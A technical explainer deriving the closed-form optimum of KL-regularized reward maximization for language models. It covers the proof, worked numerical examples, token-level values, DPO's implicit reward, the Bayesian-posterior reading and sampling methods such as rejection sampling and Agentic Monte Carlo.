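# The closed-form optimum of KL-regularized reward maximization

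## The objective and the terms it uses

KL-regularized reward maximization is a method for training a probabilistic model, most often a language model, to score well on a measure of quality, called the reward, while staying close to an existing model, called the reference policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the reference policy. Developers use the method to fit chatbots to human preferences, and many also use it to improve models at mathematics and programming. The problem has an exact solution, in which each output's probability is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by an exponential of its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

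### Policies and rewards

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token has a probability that depends on everything before it. The product of those probabilities is the probability of the whole output. For a fixed prompt, a language model is therefore a probability distribution over complete outputs y, with probabilities π(y) that sum to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, work with whole outputs instead of individual tokens, which makes the mathematics much shorter.

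The term "policy" for π comes from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and learns from numerical feedback. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and it can be random. Here the action is the whole output, and the policy is the model being trained.

A reward function r gives each output a number. The expected reward is the average score of the policy's samples:

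E_π[r] = Σ π(y)·r(y), summed over all outputs y.

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a model that answers correctly 30% of the time has an expected reward of 0.3.

### KL divergence and its two directions

For two distributions p and q over the same outputs,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y)·log(p(y)/q(y)).

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over samples x from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are equal. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

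The order of the two arguments matters. Take a target p that gives two outcomes probability 0.5 each, and a policy π that gives them 0.9 and 0.1:

KL(π‖p) = 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

KL(p‖π) = 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats

The reverse KL has the trained policy as its first argument, and the forward KL has the target first. Suppose the target gives each of two outcomes probability 0.5. The gap between the two divergences widens as the policy's probability for the second outcome falls toward zero. When the policy gives the outcomes probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the reverse KL is about 0.64 and the forward KL is about 1.61. If the policy never produces the second outcome, the reverse KL is still only ln 2, about 0.69, while the forward KL is infinite. The reverse KL stays finite because it averages over the policy's own samples, so an outcome that the policy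 never produces adds nothing to the sum. It becomes infinite if the policy can produce an outcome to which the target gives probability zero.

### What goes wrong with reward alone

If a developer maximizes only expected reward and one output has the highest reward, the best policy puts all its probability on that output, because an average cannot exceed its largest entry. This distribution is called a point mass. A policy of this kind would return the same poem every time a user asked for one.

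Korbak and colleagues call this "distribution collapse" and distinguish it from two more familiar problems in reinforcement learning, poor exploration and a flawed reward function. Fixing these problems would not prevent collapse. A training run that sampled every possible sequence would still end at the point mass. Even if the reward function correctly gave the best poem the highest score, the model would learn to write only that poem, which few people want. The paper cites studies of translation, summarization, story generation, dialogue and code generation in which maximizing reward made text less fluent and less varied.

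They concede that in translation or summarization a user may care only about the single best output. They reply that a full distribution also conveys how uncertain the model is, and that a language model's most probable output is often a poor one. The first point seems to apply to these tasks as much as to open-ended ones. The second is a weaker argument against a policy that only maximizes reward, because the most probable output need not be the one with the highest reward.

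When several outputs share the highest reward, the policy that maximizes expected reward is not unique. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies the simplest case, in which a checker gives 1 to every correct output and 0 to the rest. Any policy that produces only correct outputs then earns an expected reward of 1, whether it always repeats one proof or spreads its probability over ten thousand different ones. Maximizing reward alone therefore neither forces nor prevents collapse onto a single output, and the policy that training reaches depends on where it started and on the details of the algorithm.

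### The penalized objective

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training:

J(π) = E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term favors policies whose outputs have high reward. The second subtracts β for every nat of divergence from the reference. With β = 0.1, moving one nat further from the reference improves the objective only if it raises expected reward by more than 0.1. At β = 0 the objective is reward alone, and as β grows very large the best policy approaches the reference. The value of β has to be interpreted relative to the scale of the reward, because multiplying both r and β by ten does not change the best policy.

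The penalty has two parts, which appear when one expands the logarithm:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log π_ref(y)] + H(π).

The first part is high when the policy produces text that is likely under the reference. The second, H(π), is the entropy of the policy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu et al., 2016) compares the full penalty with a version that only adds log π_ref to the reward. The optimal policy is random under the full penalty, but without the entropy term it is deterministic, so the model would always produce one plausible, high-reward sequence.

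*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) gives three reasons for the penalty. First, it acts as an entropy bonus. Second, it keeps the policy close to the text used to train the reward model, where the model's scores are still meaningful. Third, in the paper's experiments on writing style, the penalty was part of the task, because human raters judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and relevant. On this third reading, the reference policy contains information about good text that the reward lacks, so the penalty would be useful even if every rater judged style perfectly.

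### Where the objective came from

The mathematics predates its use on language models and comes from control theory, the study of how to steer a system while keeping a specified cost low. Kappen's 2005 paper, *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, considers a system subject to random noise in which each correction by the controller adds to the cost. Under a condition relating the cost of control to the amount of noise, taking a logarithm turns a nonlinear equation into a linear one. The solution then weights each random path by exp(−cost/λ), where λ is analogous to temperature in physics. The paper has no explicit KL term.

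Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, which later papers date to 2007, includes a KL cost in a control problem. Without control, the system moves between states with given probabilities. The controller can rescale these probabilities freely, but incurs a cost equal to the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled probabilities. If v(j) is the lowest expected cost still to come from state j, the best probability of moving from state i to state j is the uncontrolled probability times exp(−v(j)), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The result for language models has the same form, a default distribution reweighted by an exponential and normalized.

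*Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010), a related method from robotics, maximizes reward while keeping the KL divergence from the observed data below a bound ε, instead of penalizing the divergence. The solution again multiplies the old distribution by an exponential, and the bound determines the temperature. Each repetition uses the latest policy as its reference, so many small steps can move the policy far from where it began. A penalty toward a fixed reference discourages this.

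Jaques and colleagues applied KL control to pretrained sequence models. They trained a network on melodies, froze a copy of it, and then trained a second copy to follow rules of music theory, with a penalty for diverging from the frozen one. The penalty was meant to preserve what the network had learned from data, since the rules could not capture everything that makes a melody good. They used the same method on text strings that encode molecules. Ziegler and colleagues then applied the objective to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model. People chose the best of four continuations or summaries, and a reward model was trained to predict their choices. The policy was then trained by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores, with the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 and 0.03 for the two summarization tasks. In the style experiments, they adjusted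 β during training to hold the divergence near a target of 6 or 10 nats, because runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different divergences.

That procedure, in which a model of human preferences supplies the reward, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the learned reward with an automatic check. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if a verifier accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. According to *Structure Over Scale* (2026), the advantage of a ground-truth check is that it avoids the danger of over-optimizing a learned and therefore imperfect reward model.

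Researchers often grade RLVR models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is plain accuracy, and larger k also rewards variety. A model that solves each of ten problems with probability 0.3 per attempt has a pass@1 of 0.3 and, if the attempts are independent, a pass@10 of about 0.97. A second model that always solves four of the problems and never solves the other six scores 0.4 on both measures, so its pass@1 is higher than the first model's but its pass@10 is much lower.

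### Recipes that keep the penalty and recipes that drop it

Some researchers who use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) no longer include the KL penalty. The dominant algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer against the group's average. According to Dymetman, GRPO optimizes the penalized objective, while Liu and colleagues (2025) and Yu and colleagues (2025) advocate removing the penalty as needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) keeps a KL penalty toward the frozen initial model, and *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) includes one in its general statement of the RLVR objective. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) gives the objective of "standard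 RLVR" as expected reward alone.

Some penalties have the same form but a different anchor. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that, without a KL term, its GRPO baseline collapsed under sparse rewards, with error rising during training. But that term, with β = 0.04, compares the policy with the recent snapshot of itself that generated the training samples. Because the snapshot changes during training, the experiment is evidence for limiting the size of each step, but provides little evidence about the value of a fixed reference. The formula below applies only to a fixed reference. Without a penalty, β = 0 and all fully correct policies tie again.

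### The closed form

For β above zero and a reward with an upper limit, exactly one distribution maximizes the penalized objective:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

The proof is a few lines of algebra, and it also shows that maximizing J(π) is equivalent to minimizing KL(π‖π*), the policy's divergence from the optimum. This divergence is easy to confuse with the penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), which measures the policy's divergence from the reference.

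A small example shows how β affects π*. Suppose the reference produces a wrong answer, with reward 0, with probability 0.9 and a right answer, with reward 1, with probability 0.1. At β = 0.5, the right answer's weight grows by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its probability under π* is 0.45. At β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the probability is above 0.999. An output that the reference never produces has probability zero under π*, whatever its reward.

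Ziegler and colleagues already stated this formula in 2019 and found a gap between it and their trained policies. The formula gives the best of all possible distributions, whereas training adjusts the weights of one network in small steps, using samples. Open questions include how close training comes to the optimum, what π* looks like when a great many outputs share the top reward, and what happens to the optimum when the reward is wrong. It is also unsettled whether the reweighting is Bayesian updating, as it is commonly described, and whether the reverse direction of the KL explains why trained models lose variety.

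## Why the optimum is the reference policy reweighted by exponentiated reward

The proof rewrites the objective so that the policy appears only inside one KL divergence. The prompt stays fixed, and every sum runs over the possible outputs for that prompt. In full, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Take the factor −β outside both sums. The reward then appears as r(y)/β, which is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), so a single logarithm can hold both terms:

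J(π) = −β·Σ π(y)·log( π(y) / [π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The quantities in square brackets are not yet a probability distribution, because they add up to Z and not to one. Dividing them by Z gives π*(y), so the bracket equals Z·π*(y). Splitting the logarithm, and using the fact that the policy's probabilities sum to one, leaves

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The term β·log Z is the same for every policy. The second term is zero when π equals π* and lowers the objective otherwise, so π* is the only maximizer and the maximum value of the objective is β·log Z.

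The last step relies on Gibbs' inequality, the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. It follows from log t ≤ t − 1, which holds for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = π*(y)/π(y) and averaging over the policy's outputs gives

−KL(π‖π*) = Σ π(y)·log(π*(y)/π(y)) ≤ Σ (π*(y) − π(y)) ≤ 0,

where the sums cover the outputs that π can produce. Equality requires the two distributions to agree on every output.

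Ziegler and colleagues stated the formula without deriving it. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022) point this out in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* and prove the formula using the reverse KL. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) follows the same steps in an appendix. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) credits the result to a 2018 paper by Levine.

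A different proof uses calculus and does not require knowing the answer in advance. *EXACT* (2026) adds a Lagrange multiplier λ, a variable that enforces the rule that probabilities sum to one, and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) times a constant, which must be 1/Z for the probabilities to sum to 1. The objective is strictly concave when β is positive, so this stationary point is the only maximum. The exponential appears because the derivative of the penalty contains a logarithm, which has to be inverted to solve for π(y). A penalty with a different derivative would give a different formula. The first proof, unlike this one, also gives the exact loss for every suboptimal policy.

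### What the proof assumes

The proof divides by β, so β must be above zero. When β = 0, there can be ties, as described earlier. Dymetman notes that there may also be no best policy, if the reward approaches a limit that no output reaches. For example, if an essay of n words earns a reward of 1 − 1/n, a longer essay is always slightly better. With any positive β, that problem has a unique solution.

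Z must also be finite. For example, suppose that outputs have lengths 1, 2, 3, ..., that the reference produces length n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and that the reward is n. Each extra unit of length multiplies an output's weight by exp(1/β)/2. At β = 2 this factor is about 0.82, so the weights shrink and Z is about 4.7. At β = 1 it is about 1.36, so the weights grow without limit and Z is infinite. A policy that always produces length n then has an objective of n − n·ln 2, or about 0.31n, so a longer output always has a higher objective. Z is finite if the reward has an upper limit, as with a verifier's 0 or 1, or if length is capped and every reward is finite.

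The third assumption is that the policy can be any distribution over outputs. A real model can represent only a limited family of distributions, which may not include π*. The identity J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*) still holds for each member of the family, so the best member is the one with the smallest KL(π‖π*), though several may tie. For example, if π* gives two outputs probability 0.5 each and the family contains only the policies (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), both have a KL(π‖π*) of about 0.37 nats and are equally good.

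The reward must also be a fixed function of the output. If an output's reward depended on how often the policy produces it, as with a novelty bonus, Z would change with the policy and the argument would fail.

### The odds rule

Z is usually impossible to compute, because it is a sum over every possible text. The ratio between two outputs does not need it:

π*(y)/π*(y′) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)]·exp((r(y) − r(y′))/β).

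The odds between two outputs under the optimum are their odds under the reference policy times a factor that depends only on the difference in their rewards. This has the same structure as Bayes' rule in odds form. The formula involves only those two outputs, so changing one output's reward does not change the odds between any two others. Outputs with equal rewards keep their reference odds.

The rule also determines how much extra reward offsets a low reference probability. A reward advantage of β multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, and an advantage of 2.3β multiplies them by about ten. If the reference produces y a hundred times less often than y′, the two become equally likely when y's reward is higher by β·ln 100, or about 4.6β, which is 0.46 at β = 0.1.

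The optimal policy depends only on differences in reward. Adding a constant c to every reward raises the objective by c for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) note in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* that the constant may differ from prompt to prompt, because each prompt has its own optimum.

Multiplying the reward without also multiplying β changes the optimum, because the formula contains the reward only as r/β. Suppose one developer scores answers 0 or 1 and another scores them −1 or +1. The second score is twice the first, minus one. Subtracting one has no effect, but doubling does, so a β of 0.1 on the second scale gives the same optimum as a β of 0.05 on the first. A multiplier that varied between prompts would act as a different β for each prompt.

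### A worked example

Suppose that there are three outputs, with reference probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and rewards (0, 1, 2). The reference's favorite output has the lowest reward. At β = 1 the three weights are

0.6·e⁰ = 0.600, 0.3·e¹ ≈ 0.815 and 0.1·e² ≈ 0.739.

They add up to Z ≈ 2.154, and dividing by Z gives probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The middle output is now the most likely, although it has neither the highest reward nor the highest reference probability. Lowering β shifts the balance toward reward:

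| β | π* | Expected reward | Penalty KL(π*‖π_ref), in nats | Objective, β·log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | (0.28, 0.38, 0.34) | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | (0.07, 0.27, 0.66) | 1.59 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | (about 10⁻⁸, 0.0001, 0.9999) | 2.00 | 2.30 | 1.77 |

At β = 1, the expected reward is 1.0645 and the penalty is 0.2970. The objective is therefore 0.7675, which equals the natural logarithm of 2.154, as the proof requires.

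Other policies do worse by exactly the predicted amount. The unchanged reference has an expected reward of 0.5 and no penalty, so its objective is 0.5. Its divergence from the optimum is 0.2675 nats, which is the difference between the optimum's objective of 0.7675 and 0.5. A policy that always produces the third output gets the full reward of 2 but has a penalty of ln 10, about 2.30, so its objective is about −0.30, lower than the reference's.

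### Outputs that the reference excludes

An output that the reference never produces has probability zero under π*, since any policy that produced it would incur an infinite penalty. If the reference gives every output positive probability and all rewards are finite, π* also gives every output positive probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that KL regularization prevents mode collapse. This guarantee is weak, since every output in the last row of the table has positive probability, but the first appears only about once in 80 million samples.

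Exact zeros are also rare in the reference policy, since a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability. By the odds rule, an output that is 10³⁰ times less likely than another under the reference needs a reward advantage of about 69β to become equally likely under the optimal policy. At β = 0.1 that is 6.9, which is impossible if the reward runs from 0 to 1. An output with nonzero reference probability can therefore still be excluded in practice.

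### The value β·log Z and the cost of missing the optimum

Z is an average under the reference, so the highest value of the objective is

V = β·log E_ref[exp(r(y)/β)].

This value lies between the reference's expected reward and the highest reward. In the example, it rises from 0.5 toward 2 as β falls. It resembles an average that gives extra weight to high rewards, and that extra weight grows as β falls.

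Because the average is over answers from the reference policy, a developer can estimate V before training begins. In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) sample eight answers per prompt from the reference and average exp(r/β). They then train the policy on one new answer per prompt at a time, using least squares to fit β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to r(y) − V. With the exact V, the optimum fits perfectly, because taking logarithms of the closed form gives β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y) − V. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics problems took 11 hours, compared with 20 for GRPO, and accuracy on the main test was 76.2%, compared with 73.2% for GRPO.

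Estimating V is harder when β is small, because rare correct answers then dominate the average. If the reference solves a problem 5% of the time, eight samples contain no correct answer in about two cases out of three, and the estimate is then zero. The true value is 0.14 at β = 0.5 but 0.70 at β = 0.1. Brantley and colleagues use β = 0.5 for the estimate, to make it smoother, and 0.001 for training. This mismatch removes the guarantee of a perfect fit. For a problem that the reference solves half the time, V at β = 0.5 is 0.72, so a perfect fit would require each correct answer's log-probability to rise by 0.28/0.001, or about 280 nats. No policy can do that, since the total probability of correct answers can at most double. The good test results therefore support the training method, but they don't show that the policy came close to π*.

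For any policy, the gap to the best possible objective is

J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π*).

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses this relation to justify reward minus KL penalty as a score for comparing training methods. If β and the reward are fixed, the policy with the higher score is closer to π*, so comparing policies doesn't require computing Z, although measuring their absolute distance from π* does.

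*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a policy is within ε of the best objective exactly when it is within ε/β nats of the optimum. At β = 1, a shortfall of 0.01 means a divergence of 0.01 nats. At β = 0.001, the same shortfall allows a divergence of 10 nats, so a policy can be nearly optimal by the objective and still differ greatly from π*.

### The lowest KL cost for a given reward

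The optimum also has the smallest penalty of any policy with the same expected reward. Suppose that some other policy π earns at least as much reward as π*. Since π* has the higher objective,

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) < E_π*[r] − β·KL(π*‖π_ref).

Since the reward on the left is at least as large as the reward on the right, the inequality requires a larger penalty on the left. Any other policy that matches the reward of π* therefore diverges more from the reference.

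In the three-output example, one such route is to choose the third output outright in 37.6% of cases and sample from the reference otherwise. This gives the same expected reward as π* at β = 1, which is 1.064, but the penalty is 0.38 nats instead of 0.30. The resulting probabilities are about (0.37, 0.19, 0.44). The mixture is less efficient because it scales down the probabilities of the first two outputs by the same factor, although the second has the higher reward.

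Varying β traces out a curve of the lowest possible KL divergence for each level of expected reward. Dymetman shows that the slope of this curve is 1/β, so at β = 0.1 a small further gain in reward raises the KL divergence at a rate of ten nats per unit of reward. The curve becomes steeper as the reward rises. Some methods, such as the robotics method of Peters and colleagues, set a hard limit on the KL divergence instead of penalizing it. If the limit is tight enough to affect the solution, the best policy within it lies on the same curve and is π* for some β.

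### The optimum one token at a time

*From r to Q* (2024) treats each token, instead of the whole output, as one action, chosen given the text so far. The total penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), can also be split by token. It equals the expected sum, over the tokens of an output, of the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that this equivalence holds when there is no discounting, meaning that later penalties count as much as earlier ones.

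To find the optimal next-token probabilities, define the value of a prefix, the text generated so far, as

V(prefix) = β·log E_ref[exp(r(y)/β) | prefix].

The average covers every way in which the reference might complete the text. For an empty prefix this is β·log Z, and for a finished output it is the reward. Adding up π* over all outputs that begin with a given prefix gives

π*(prefix) = π_ref(prefix)·exp(V(prefix)/β)/Z.

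The probability of the next token is the probability of the longer prefix divided by that of the shorter one. Z cancels, which leaves

π*(token | prefix) = π_ref(token | prefix)·exp((V(prefix + token) − V(prefix))/β).

Each token's reference probability grows or shrinks according to how much the token changes the value. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole output cancels all the intermediate values and returns the original formula. The values also obey a recursion, which *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives by working backward from the last step:

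V(prefix) = β·log Σ π_ref(token | prefix)·exp(V(prefix + token)/β), summed over possible next tokens.

The optimal probability of a next token depends on the token's value, which in turn depends on the rewards of all the outputs that could follow. Suppose that the reference starts with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5. Every output that starts with A has a reward of 1. After B, the reference is equally likely to produce an output with a reward of 0 or one with a reward of 2. Both tokens lead to an average reward of 1 under the reference, but at β = 1 their values differ: V(A) is 1 and V(B) is ln(0.5 + 0.5·e²), about 1.43. The optimum therefore starts with B 61% of the time at β = 1, and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1.

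B is worth more because the policy can still shift probability toward the better output after choosing it. At β = 1, the optimal policy then produces that output with probability 0.88, for an expected reward of 1.76. Subtracting the KL penalty of 0.33 nats for this shift gives B a value of 1.43. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the general point that a prefix's value includes future KL penalties.

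Some methods use a simpler value. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) scores a prefix by the plain average reward that the reference would earn by finishing it. In the example, A and B would both score 1, so the first token would stay at 50–50. This is optimal if the policy may change only the next token and the reference then writes the rest, but it is not the optimum for the whole output.

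The token-level formula also needs a correction when some of the text comes from outside the model, such as search results. Suppose that after token B, a coin flip that the policy cannot influence decides whether the reward is 0 or 2. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) defines values in such problems with an ordinary average over outside events. B is then worth 1, the same as A, so the best policy chooses each half the time. Without this correction, the whole-output formula would make the coin more likely to give the reward of 2. The whole-output formula is exact for plain text generation because the model chooses every token.

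Computing exact values is infeasible for long texts, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ continuations of 100 tokens. A trained model has to approximate the effect of all of them in a single next-token prediction. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows that every distribution defined by scores on whole sequences has an exact next-token counterpart, and vice versa. Predicting one token at a time is therefore no obstacle in principle. However, this result concerns mathematical functions, and a network of limited size may be unable to compute the required function.

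### The implicit reward

The closed form also works backward. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z.

This is the basis of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, without a separate reward model. DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one answer is a logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β·log Z cancels from the difference. This leaves β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for each answer. A developer can compute this term, called the implicit reward, from the two models' probabilities. Training adjusts the policy until these implicit rewards predict the recorded preferences. *FestDPO* (2026) restates the conclusion that, under the Bradley–Terry assumption, DPO and KL-regularized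 reward maximization have the same optimal policy.

Yamashita and colleagues point out that any policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. With r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the weight π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) equals π(y), and Z is one. Even a badly trained model is therefore optimal for its implicit reward, so having one is not evidence that a policy is good. Only comparison with real preferences or a real verifier can reveal the fault.

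## Reading the optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that possibility is true, and rescales the products to sum to one. The closed form does the same, with the reference probability of y in place of the prior and exp(r(y)/β) in place of the likelihood. Korbak and colleagues argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that training with a KL penalty actually approximates a Bayesian posterior.

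### The argument

The first premise is that the reference policy is a prior. Before training, π_ref already gives every text a probability.

The second premise turns the reward into evidence. Korbak and colleagues define an event O, "optimality", which a text y satisfies with probability exp(r(y)). They assume that rewards are never above zero, so that exp(r(y)) is never above one, and they set β to 1. Suppose that r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that y is inoffensive. Then exp(r(y)) is that probability, and O is the event that the text is inoffensive. Bayes' rule gives

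p(y | O) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y))/p(O),

which is π* at β = 1. The normalizer Z is p(O), the chance that a random text from the reference is inoffensive. For any other β, one divides the reward by β first.

The third premise concerns training. A posterior is often too complicated to compute, and variational inference is a standard way around this. It searches a family of simpler distributions for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. For rewards that never exceed zero, every policy satisfies

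log p(O) ≥ E_π[r(y)]/β − KL(π‖π_ref).

Statisticians call the right-hand side the evidence lower bound. Here it equals J(π)/β, and by the identity proved earlier, it is less than log p(O) by exactly KL(π‖π*). Maximizing the penalized objective is therefore variational inference, where the variational family is the set of policies the network can represent.

The earlier example, with a wrong answer at probability 0.9 and a right answer at 0.1, illustrates the bound. Subtracting 1 from both rewards makes them −1 and 0 and leaves π* unchanged. At β = 0.5, the right answer satisfies O with probability 1 and the wrong one with probability e⁻², about 0.135. Then p(O) ≈ 0.222, and the posterior probability of the right answer is 0.1/0.222, or 0.45, as before. The bound for the unchanged reference is −0.9/0.5 = −1.80, while log p(O) is −1.51, so the reference is 0.29 nats from the posterior.

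Korbak and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty turns reward maximization into distribution matching, and they argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. As evidence, they note that reward maximization without the penalty degrades the model. They also point to Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes the forward KL to a target, is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, and obtains results comparable to those of penalized reward maximization. This shows that distribution matching can work without reinforcement learning. But penalized reward maximization and matching π* are algebraically the same, so the evidence can't establish which description of the objective is correct. It also leaves open whether π* is the target a developer should want.

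### Choosing a target and approximating it

The Bayesian reading splits fine-tuning into two steps. The first, which Korbak and colleagues call modeling, is to choose the target distribution. Developers usually multiply π_ref by an exponentiated reward, but one who wants a chatbot never to curse could instead multiply it by 1 for texts without curses and by 0 for the rest. The second step, inference, is to produce samples that approximate the target. If a fine-tuned model behaves badly, either step may be at fault, and the remedies differ because a better optimizer can't fix a target that omits something people care about.

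The second step can be done by variational inference or by supervised training on samples from the reference, with each sample weighted by exp(r/β). *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) shows that this weighted training minimizes the forward KL, KL(π*‖π), and treats ordinary reinforcement learning as an approximation to the same projection. Maximizing the penalized objective instead minimizes the reverse KL, KL(π‖π*). The two minimizations have the same solution if the network can represent π*, but otherwise they can lead to different policies.

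A developer can also sample from π* without changing any weights. The simplest method is rejection sampling, which draws an output from the reference and accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. If the output is rejected, the method draws again. The accepted outputs follow π* exactly. In the two-answer example, this takes about 4.5 draws per accepted output at β = 0.5 and about ten at β = 0.1. When good outputs are rare and β is small, the method needs too many draws to be practical.

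*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that steers sampling while the text is being generated. The target is the base model's probability times a "potential", a score for the whole text. The potential can come from a preference model, a verifier or, in a search for harmful outputs, a detector of bad behavior. The method generates many texts in parallel and, at intervals, discards unpromising ones and copies promising ones. It selects them using a learned "twist function", which estimates the expected potential of a partial text's completions. If the potential is exp(r/β), the ideal twist is exp(V/β), where V is the value of a prefix from the token-level formula.

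The same techniques can test a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which Zhao and colleagues treat as another inference method. They compute a lower and an upper bound on log Z. The gap between these bounds is an upper bound on the sum of the KL divergences, one in each direction, between the samples' distribution and the target. Computing the upper bound on log Z requires an exact sample from the target, which limits where the test is practical.

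### Agentic Monte Carlo

Sampling matters most when a developer can't train the model, and many of the strongest models are available only through an interface that returns text. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, use such a model as the prior for agents, which are systems that take a series of actions in an environment. They record trial runs and train a smaller model to predict how much reward is still to come. They then start 15 runs in parallel. At one or two chosen steps, they redraw the set of runs with replacement, favoring runs with high predicted reward. The distribution of the weighted runs approaches π* as the number of runs grows.

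The experiments covered online shopping (WebShop), elementary science experiments (SciWorld) and crafting items from recipes (TextCraft). The table gives average scores for two OpenAI models. "Best of 15" means running the agent 15 times without redrawing and keeping the run with the highest reward.

| Task | Model | One run | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
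| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| SciWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| TextCraft | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

In most rows, making 15 attempts and keeping the best accounts for the larger part of the gain over one run. Redrawing adds a smaller amount, and on TextCraft it made GPT-5.1 worse. Hwang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1's short, confident runs gave the value model too little variety to learn from, so some good runs were discarded. Their analysis shows that redrawing can hurt even with a perfect value model, because it raises the expected average reward of the runs but not necessarily the highest one. For example, if one of two runs is certain to succeed and the other is certain to fail, best-of-two always succeeds, whereas redrawing at β = 1 loses the good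 run about 7% of the time.

On SciWorld, the method with a 3-billion-parameter model and 25 runs outscored published results for the same model trained with GRPO. The method's score is again that of its best run, so this compares two ways of using computation and is weak evidence about how closely either one approaches π*.

The experiments depart from the posterior in other ways. The reported scores come from the run with the highest reward, whereas a draw from π* would choose among the final runs in proportion to their weights. The value model also predicts the plain average of future reward instead of the value V. Hwang and colleagues count the environment's responses as part of the prior. If those responses are random, the posterior favors lucky runs as well as good decisions, which is the problem with the coin flip in the token-level example. A developer can make many attempts in a simulator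 and keep a lucky one, but an agent that acts once in the world can't choose among attempts.

### When the exponentiated reward is a likelihood

The likelihood of O given y is a probability, so it can't exceed one. If the reward has a maximum r_max, then exp((r(y) − r_max)/β) is at most one, and subtracting r_max doesn't change π*. In rejection sampling, O is the event that the sampler keeps the output.

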